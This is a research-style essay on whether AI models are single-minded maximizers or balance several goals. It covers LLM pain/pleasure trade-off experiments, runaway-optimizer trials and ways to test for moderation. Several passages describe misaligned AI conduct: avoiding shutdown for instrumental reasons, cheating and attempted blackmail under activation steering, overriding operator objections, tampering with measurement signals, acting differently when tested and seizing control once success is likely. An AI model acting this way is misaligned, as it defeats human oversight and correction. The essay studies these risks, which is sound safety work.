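Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Averaging several answers reduces variance, but this helps little when an agent cannot undo its actions.

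Incoherence here is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as the model becomes more reliable. If a larger model cuts bias² from 30 to 4 and variance from 10 to 6, its incoherence rises from 25% to 60%. The measurements also required tasks with known right answers, and an agent can be erratic about means while being steady about ends, like a chess player who opens differently in every game but always tries to win.

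### Points against pain

The evidence for something more like an organism comes from tests of trade-offs. Keeling and colleagues adapted the experiments on crabs and other animals for nine language models. They told each model to get as many points as it could. Choosing 1, 2 or 3 earned that many points. In a control test, every model chose 3 in all 50 runs. The researchers then added that choosing 3 would also cause "a momentary feeling of pain", at a level from 1 to 10. In a separate experiment, 3 was painless but choosing 2 would bring pleasure. They ran each version 50 times.

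| Model | Pain for choosing 3 | Pleasure for choosing 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Switched at level 3 | Never gave up the points |
| GPT-4o | Switched at level 3 | Switched at level 5 |
| Command R+ | Switched at level 6 | Mostly took the pleasure from level 5, but also at level 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | Mostly avoided pain at every level | Mostly took the pleasure at every level |
| LLaMA 3.1-405b | Mostly took the points at every level | Mostly took the points at every level |
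| LLaMA 3.1-8b | Mostly avoided pain at every level | No clear pattern |
| Claude 3 Opus | Always avoided pain | Mostly took the points at every level |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Always avoided pain | Always took the points |
| PaLM 2 | Always avoided pain | Always took the points |

"Switched" marks the first level at which the model gave up the points in most runs. The change could be abrupt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the points in all 50 runs at level 2, in 15 at level 3 and in none at level 4.

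The wording strongly affected the models' choices. When Keeling and colleagues described the pain in words, Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched from seeking points to avoiding pain at "moderate", and Command R+ did so at "very intense". But Command R+ returned to seeking points when the pain was "excruciating". GPT-4o, which had accepted pain at numerical levels 1 and 2, avoided even "extremely mild" pain in 45 of 50 runs.

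A maximizer with a single score could produce any of the clear switches. Suppose a model maximizes its points minus w times the level of pain. Choosing 3 then scores 3 − w × pain and choosing 2 scores 2, so the model gives up the extra point once w × pain exceeds 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o behaved like agents with w between 1/3 and 1/2. For Command R+, w would be between 1/6 and 1/5, and for the models that always avoided pain it would be above 1.

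The models also lacked the animals' changing needs. A hungry chicken with a sore joint behaves differently from a well-fed one, but the models began every run in the same condition, so no need could build up or go away. Their choices therefore resemble the way an organism weighs costs and benefits, but not the way that weighing shifts from hour to hour as its needs change.

*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) describes how a single goal could also explain results with other penalties, such as shutdown or deletion. If a model's only goal is to earn points over many rounds, it should avoid shutdown, which would stop it from earning more. It should avoid a slight loss of ability less strongly, and human oversight hardly at all. The apparent balance between points and survival would then be instrumental convergence within a game.

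Keeling and colleagues do not regard their results as evidence that the models feel anything, or even as enough to make the models serious candidates for sentience. A model might represent how strongly pain motivates people without being motivated by it. They suggested looking inside the models to find out, and others have since done so. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) uses the same prompts to trace the decision inside one model. *The Pain Axis* (2026) and *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) go further and argue that models act on what they represent as good or bad. Even so, a representation could guide a model's actions without the model experiencing anything.

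### Conflicts between trained values

Developers commonly want a model to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims can conflict. Keeling and colleagues suspect that such a conflict explains the models that never switched. These models may have learned from harmlessness training to avoid pain at any level, and from helpfulness training to collect the points that the user had asked for. This would explain why Gemini 1.5 Pro always gave up points to avoid pain but never for pleasure. Claude 3 Opus refused to play in 38 of 50 runs when the pain was "extremely intense", and in 48 of 50 when the pleasure was "very intense", apparently because it associated such pleasure with addiction.

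The refusals look like limits that the model will not trade away, but with only one point at stake, a large enough weight on harm would produce the same behaviour. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, models often did worse work for a harmful cause without refusing, which is closer to a compromise. Wang and colleagues likewise found that a question attracted models if a good answer could be very helpful and put them off if an answer might do harm.

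The same model can therefore seem to follow a rule in one setting and make trade-offs in another. This is a little like how animals have fixed reflexes but also make more flexible choices. But an animal's values serve its own body, while the values in these tests mostly concern what users want and what might hurt them.

### Looking after two needs for a hundred steps

Testing whether a model would keep a need satisfied over time requires a series of choices. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this with Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024. The model had to keep a level within 10 units of a target. At each step, the level changed at random and the model chose how much to consume, which raised the level. Each unit consumed earned 1 point, but if the level left the range, the model lost 10 points for every unit between the level and the target. Each model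 had ten trials of 100 steps and could see the whole history of the current trial.

Both models usually kept a single level in range. With two independent levels they sometimes succeeded, but in other trials they started well and then let one level rise out of control. In the most extreme case, GPT-4o mini kept the first level close to its target throughout. For the second, it consumed 15 units at step 31, then 20, then 25, and kept increasing the amount by 5 with few interruptions. The second level finished 10,978 units above its target. At step 98 the model earned 320 points for consuming 320 units and lost more than 106,000 points for the excess.

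Another test had two open-ended goals with diminishing returns, and the model could divide up to 10 units between them at each step. Keeping the goals balanced earned the most. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with mixed choices, but from step 11 on it put all 10 units into the first goal. The final totals were 1,076 for the first goal and 154 for the second. A hint about balance in the instructions helped but did not prevent such failures.

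Pihlakas and Kuriakose say that these models "systematically resemble runaway optimisers" when they fail, and they offer four possible explanations.

One explanation is that the model imitates its own past actions. Language models are good at continuing patterns, and after 15, 20 and 25 the pattern continues with 30. This fits the steady increases and the repetition of "10, 0". It also fits a test with a renewable resource, in which GPT-4o mini kept harvesting 2, 3 and 4 units in rotation although the stock was full and it could have taken more. Imitation would also explain why the problems start late, since a pattern needs time to form. Hiding the history would be an easy way to check this, because the current levels give the model enough information to act well.

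They also suggest that a model that is unsure what to do falls back on maximizing. The scoring may have encouraged this by giving a point for every unit consumed. But the test with one level also rewarded consumption, and the models mostly stopped in time. A general habit of maximizing would not explain why GPT-4o mini managed one level well while the other went out of control.

A third possibility is that training has led models to add up separate rewards, so that a gain on one goal can offset any loss on another. This could explain why a model neglects one goal, but it does not explain the runaway level, because a model that added up the points at step 98 would have stopped consuming.

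Finally, a long and repetitive task might gradually shift the model's internal state away from normal, somewhat as boredom or stress does in people. This is hard to assess without looking inside the model. On the evidence so far, self-imitation explains the most with the fewest assumptions, though Pihlakas and Kuriakose have not tested any of the four explanations.

The runaway trials also suggest that an inconsistent system may act like a maximizer for long enough to do damage. GPT-4o mini kept increasing a single quantity within a trial, but its behavior differed from trial to trial, so Hägele and colleagues would count much of the error as variance.

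Both of the language models tested are old, and neither was trained to reason at length before answering. Pihlakas and Kuriakose leave open how to test reasoning models on these tasks. They think such models might be especially prone to self-imitation, because they sometimes go over the same problem repeatedly.

### Would more reinforcement learning make models ruthless?

Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers encourages a model to persist, but not to take into account anything the check does not measure. If developers do more of this training, on longer tasks, models might pursue goals more single-mindedly. Such training could strengthen behaviour like the work-arounds in Anthropic's October report, although we cannot tell from the incidents alone which part of training was responsible.

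Hägele and colleagues share part of this worry, despite their main conclusion. They divide bias into error from not fully learning the training objective and error from an objective that differs from what the developers wanted. They fear that as models improve, the first kind of bias and the variance will shrink towards zero, leaving a badly chosen objective to account for most of the remaining error. For example, if variance contributes 6 units of error, imperfect learning 3 and the wrong objective 1, cutting the first two by 90% reduces the total from 10 units to 1.9 but raises the share due to the wrong objective from 10% to 53%.

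Against this, they argue that it is very hard to make a system behave as an optimizer of one fixed goal. They say that almost none of the possible systems of this general type do so, and that they see no reason why this property should be easier to train into a model than any other. This has the same weakness as the argument from counting reward functions, because training does not pick a system at random. Developers who reward success on long tasks are making the effort needed to produce such an optimizer.

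The experiments on preferences give a more direct reason for doubt. If rewarding a kind of work simply taught models to prefer it, the most capable models should prefer tedious tasks most strongly, but Wang and colleagues found the opposite. However, a model that avoids tedious tasks when it has a choice may still pursue an assigned task relentlessly.

Researchers also disagree about whether coherence would be bad. Mazeika and colleagues find coherent preferences alarming because the preferences can be objectionable and the model may act on them. Ajayi and colleagues want more coherence, because we cannot trust an agent if its behaviour in one case is no guide to its behaviour in the next. Both views can be right, because coherence makes a model act more reliably on its values, whether they are good or bad. More coherence is therefore worrying only to the extent that we doubt the values.

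Pihlakas and Kuriakose would change how developers combine rewards. If a model's total reward is its helpfulness score plus its harmlessness score, then scores of 10 and 0 count the same as 5 and 5. If the total is the sum of the scores' square roots, the balanced pair earns 4.5 and the lopsided pair 3.2. They expect that training with functions like the square root, or with targets like those of a body, would make balance the best strategy for earning reward. A model might still fail to learn that strategy, as the agents in Pihlakas's gridworld failed to learn when to stop eating.

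## Whether flexible trade-offs between goals signal lower risk

If training did produce a system that balanced its goals well, many people would find it less alarming than the paperclip machine, because it would behave more like the animal that stops eating to look for water. It would also come closer to satisfying AE-1, the consciousness indicator that refers to competing goals. Das (2023), in *Agency in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proposes using such indicators to monitor AI systems as they develop, so that we can encourage helpful systems and discourage malicious ones. But an indicator of agency can show at most that a system pursues goals, and we would still need to know which goals.

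We can write out the inference from trade-offs to safety as follows:

1. The system trades its goals off flexibly.
2. So it has several goals.
3. So no single goal dominates.
4. So the system will not pursue any goal to extremes.
5. So it is less dangerous than a single-minded system.

### A counterexample to each step

Flexible trade-offs don't show that a system has more than one final goal. A chess program may give up a knight for a better position in one game and keep the knight in another. As Dung notes, we can sometimes understand such a program better by attributing goals to it, such as capturing the opponent's queen. But it values pieces and positions only as means to winning.

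A system with several goals may have a dominant one that we overlook because the stakes are small. Suppose an agent gets 0.01 points for every dollar it owns, without limit, and 10 points for a tidy workshop. If we offer it $100 to leave the workshop messy, it refuses, because $100 is worth 1 point. If we offer it $1 million, it accepts, because that is worth 10,000 points. Someone who saw only the small offers would conclude that it cared more about tidiness than money.

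A system may pursue its goals to extremes even if no single goal dominates. For example, a machine whose goals are to make as many paperclips and as many staples as possible, in equal numbers, would divide its steel carefully between the two but still use all the steel it could get.

Finally, a system with modest goals can do serious harm. A farmer who wants only one more field may drain the last marsh where a rare frog lives. A chess program is single-minded, but it is harmless because it can only play chess. The danger depends on what a system can do and how much weight it gives to others, and we can learn little about either by counting its goals.

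### People as a test case

People have many drives and switch between them all day, so they are a good test of the argument. If flexible trade-offs lead to moderation, most people should have limited wants, and some evidence suggests that they do.

In *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, Bain and Bongiorno (2022) asked 7,860 people how much money they would need for their absolutely ideal life. According to CUSP's summary of the research, *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, the options ran from $10,000 to $100 billion. Fewer than 25% chose the largest sum, and most thought $10 million or less would be enough.

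Some economists replied that Richard Easterlin and colleagues had already shown that wants are insatiable, using American surveys from 1975 to 1991. In *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, Bain and Bongiorno reanalyse the full dataset of 11,865 people and argue that the earlier conclusion relied on highly selective use of the data.

Their question was hypothetical, though, and someone who now thinks $10 million would be enough might want $20 million after getting it. Research on happiness doesn't reveal an obvious stopping point either. In *The Happiness of Millionaires*, Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues found that wealthier millionaires were happier than other millionaires only above about $8 million in one sample and $10 million in another, and the differences were modest. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires*, the researcher Matthew Killingsworth says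 that happiness keeps rising with money, even among millionaires. But the amount of money that would make people happiest may not be the amount at which they stop pursuing it.

For questions of risk, the minority with unlimited wants matters more than the average person. The people who chose $100 billion presumably also eat when hungry, rest when tired and make time for friends. We could not identify them by checking whether they trade off their goals flexibly, because everyone does. They are probably more common among the very rich and powerful than in the general population, since people with limited wants have a reason to stop seeking more sooner.

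Limited wants can also add up. If eight billion people each wanted $10 million, together they would want $80 quadrillion, many times the world's total wealth. Developers can run many copies of an AI system, so a modest want in each copy could become very large in total.

People's treatment of other species is a counterexample to the last step of the argument. Many people care about the endangered chimpanzees that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, and try to protect them. But people could take the chimpanzees' land while keeping their own, and concern for the animals often had too little influence to prevent this. The comparison with a single AI is imperfect, because humanity consists of competing groups and nobody decides for all of them. One agent that cared about chimpanzees might find it easier to hold back.

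### Drives that do not switch off

Moderation also depends on drives weakening once an animal has met its needs, and this can fail. When Keramati and Gutkin simulated their bonus for very tasty food, an agent with only ordinary food settled at its set point, while one with tastier food of the same energy content settled above it. The overeating agent still made trade-offs, weighing the taste of the food against the penalty for being too full.

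What makes an animal seek something can also differ from what satisfies its need and makes it stop. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water and were then given a second key. When the second key delivered water to the mouth, the animals soon pecked it often and gradually stopped as they became less thirsty, but they showed no interest in it when it delivered the same amount straight to the stomach. When water came by both routes, they stopped after the same total amount, however much of it they had tasted.

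#### Wanting without liking

We normally assume that people want things because they like them. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the neuroscientist Kent Berridge recalls that he and his colleagues assumed this too until the late 1980s. Most researchers then thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure of a reward.

The group measured pleasure by watching rats' faces. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in two brain regions involved in reward. These rats never ate or drank voluntarily, but they still licked their lips normally when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made other rats pursue food more, but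 they showed no sign of enjoying it more.

A later experiment separated the two even further. Whenever rats encountered a rod that gave mildly painful shocks, the experimenters stimulated the amygdala, a region connected with the brain's reward circuits. Rats normally avoid the rod after one or two shocks, but the stimulated rats kept touching it and climbed over a barrier to reach it. When the experimenters paired the same stimulation with either sugar or cocaine, the rats pursued only the one paired with the stimulation.

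Some of the human evidence comes from patients with Parkinson's disease. Up to 45% of those who take drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, which sometimes lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or eating. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who became addicted wanted alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. Robinson and Berridge argue that repeated drug use makes some people's dopamine systems much more reactive to reminders of the drug, and that this can last for years. People are not equally vulnerable, and 25–40% of those who try heroin become addicted.

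*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* describes Edmund Rolls's theory, which connects wanting and liking more closely. According to the theory, genes specify certain rewards as goals, and this explains both why an animal works for a reward and how it feels on getting it. Evolution would then not have to specify wanting and liking separately. But even if they have a common origin, a drug or an injury could affect only one of them, so the theory does not rule out the kind of failure that Robinson and Berridge describe.

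Their findings also complicate Cabanac's proposal that animals compare their needs by pleasure. The rats kept returning to the rod even though the shocks were still unpleasant, so pleasure alone cannot have determined their choices.

Addicted people remain flexible. They respond to incentives and threats, often choose when to take a drug, and can be ingenious in finding money and a seller. Flight attendants who smoke typically have no craving for most of a long flight, when they know they cannot smoke, but begin to crave a cigarette as landing approaches. Someone who watched them only in mid-air would see little sign of addiction. An agent can therefore be good at choosing between goals even though one of them has far too much weight, and that goal may have little effect until the agent has a chance to pursue it.

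### Switching well between goals is an ability

An agent will usually survive longer and achieve more if it responds to the right need at the right time. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) tested two ways of doing this. Their simulated agents moved around a grid with four resources, each most plentiful in a different area. Each agent had to keep four internal levels, which fell steadily, near a set point of 5.

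One kind of agent learned from a single reward that combined all four needs. The other had a separate module for each need, which scored each possible move by how much it would help with that need. The agent added up the scores and usually made the move with the highest total. This is still a form of maximization, but the agent combines the needs when it chooses an action instead of when it receives a reward.

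The agent with modules reached stable levels sooner. It also needed almost no random exploration, whereas the other agent did better if it spent longer moving at random at the start. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that when one module leads the agent towards its own resource, the other modules learn about places they would not have led it to.

Halfway through training, the experimenters fixed one of the levels at 20, a value neither agent had experienced before, and nothing the agents did could change it. The agent with modules kept its other three levels steady, while the single-reward agent's levels were disturbed and did not clearly recover. The world was small and artificial, but the result shows why skill at managing several needs might make an agent harder to disrupt. That is useful in a rescue robot but would be a drawback in a system that its operators were trying to stop by disabling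 one of its parts.

Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, including Seth, argue more broadly in *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) that many proposed indicators of consciousness are also useful for general intelligence. For example, like Man and Damasio, they expect an agent with something at stake to keep adapting in new situations. Having something at stake could strengthen the case that a system is conscious and also make the system more capable of harm.

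The first half of that conclusion is less secure than the second. Chandaria and colleagues point out that our theories of consciousness come mainly from studying humans, who are both conscious and intelligent. Some indicators may therefore reflect our intelligence and have little to do with our experience. We can work out independently why the ability to switch strategies would help an agent in an unfamiliar situation, but we can't infer from this whether the agent feels anything.

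They also discuss work by Sofroniew and colleagues, who found patterns of activity corresponding to emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern made the model more likely to cheat on its tasks and, in an early unreleased version, to attempt blackmail. Strengthening the "calm" pattern had the opposite effect. The model probably learned these patterns from human writing, and they are not evidence that it feels desperate. But the findings suggest that a mechanism for adjusting behaviour to circumstances can make a system safer or more dangerous, depending on how well it is regulated.

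### Objections as reasons to stop

There is also an argument that flexible agents are safer, because drastic plans affect many things at once, and the more an agent cares about, the more likely it is that something will count against such a plan. Omohundro's chess robot has no reason to listen when someone objects to its plan, because its utility function doesn't include objections. An agent that also cares about honesty, people's comfort and their consent could find several reasons to abandon the same plan.

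This works only if the agent gives enough weight to the people affected. Suppose an objection from its operator subtracts 5 points from a plan's value. The agent gives up a plan worth 3 points but goes ahead with one worth 50. The flexibility that lets it drop the first plan also lets it override the operator on the second. Where the possible harm is very large, a fixed rule that the agent must stop when told might be safer than a trade-off.

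Dung finds similar uncertainty about systems that can reflect on and revise their goals. Such systems might be harder to predict and control, but Müller and Cannon have argued that they might also be less prone to dangerous forms of power-seeking. Some flexibility is necessary for this kind of safety, because an agent that cannot change its mind will never respond to a good objection, but it is not sufficient, because an agent can also change its mind for the worse.

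### More informative tests

If a system makes trade-offs, more than one thing affects its choices. To find out how far it would pursue its goals, we need to observe it in situations where a moderate agent and an unlimited one would behave differently.

Psychologists test whether an animal's effort stops once its need is met by feeding it before offering it a chance to work for the same food. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (van Swieten and Bogacz, 2020) describes experiments with salt, which is rewarding to an animal that lacks sodium but can be unpleasant to one that has enough. In one experiment, animals that were short of sodium learned that a signal predicted salt. Their dopamine neurons responded to the signal when they were tested while short of sodium, but responded to neither the signal nor the salt when they had enough.

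An agent that keeps working may have an open-ended goal or a habit. Dung distinguishes agents that work out the value of an outcome before they act from agents that have learned which actions tend to have good results. The second kind may continue for a while after the outcome has lost its value. We could tell a habit from an open-ended goal by giving the agent time to learn that further effort brings no benefit, then seeing whether it stops.

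An agent's response to a surplus can indicate whether its goal has a set point or is open-ended. If an animal has 4 units of a resource and ideally wants 10, it gains nothing from 12 more, because it ends up 6 units above the ideal instead of 6 below. An agent with a set point should turn down very large offers if it has to consume everything at once, whereas an agent with an open-ended goal should accept them.

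If the agent can store the surplus, the result is harder to interpret, because an animal with limited needs may still save food for the winter. A more revealing test would be whether the agent eventually stops adding to its store. An agent that only has to stay above a minimum may also accept a surplus because the surplus does no harm.

To test whether an agent accepts interruption, we should interrupt it when it is close to finishing its work or badly short of something it needs, and check whether it tries to delay us or restart itself later. Interrupting it only after it has finished tells us little, because it loses nothing by stopping then.

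**Do its priorities hold when the stakes are large?** The agent with the tidy workshop would fail this test, because it gives up tidiness for $1 million. Testers can raise the stakes gradually and check whether the system starts to choose the same goal every time, which would be a warning sign. But they cannot safely offer it real control over a country, and Zhou and Ackerman's experiments with essay prizes suggest that its answers to imaginary offers may not predict its actions.

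#### Passing without the right disposition

A trained system could pass all four tests without being moderate:

| Test | Reassuring result | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Effort after the need is met | It stops | It has tampered with the signal that measures its need |
| Surplus | It leaves the surplus alone | It has no use for it yet |
| Interruption | It stops when told | It expects to continue later |
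| Large stakes | It keeps its priorities | It has worked out that the stakes are not real |

Training on the tests would make the results even harder to interpret. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) questions the common belief that a model will pursue its training objective, and the same doubt applies to rewards for moderation. If developers reward a system for stopping at 100 paperclips, it might learn to value having enough, or it might learn to stop only in situations that resemble its training.

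A system that can tell when people are testing it could behave differently at other times. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls this ability situational awareness and emphasizes that it does not require consciousness. The system needs only to recognize its circumstances and adjust its actions to them.

An agent that would try to seize control only if its chance of success were above 95% will cooperate in every test where the chance is lower, and it need not be deceiving anyone when it does. Its behaviour could change as soon as it became more capable or its operators gave it more access, even if its goals stayed the same.

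Passing a test is more informative when testers use situations that the developers did not train on and compare the system's behaviour with what they find inside it. If a system fails, testers should check that it has learned how to stop before concluding that its goal is open-ended. Pihlakas's gridworld agents, for example, had a satiable goal but had not learned to regulate their food.
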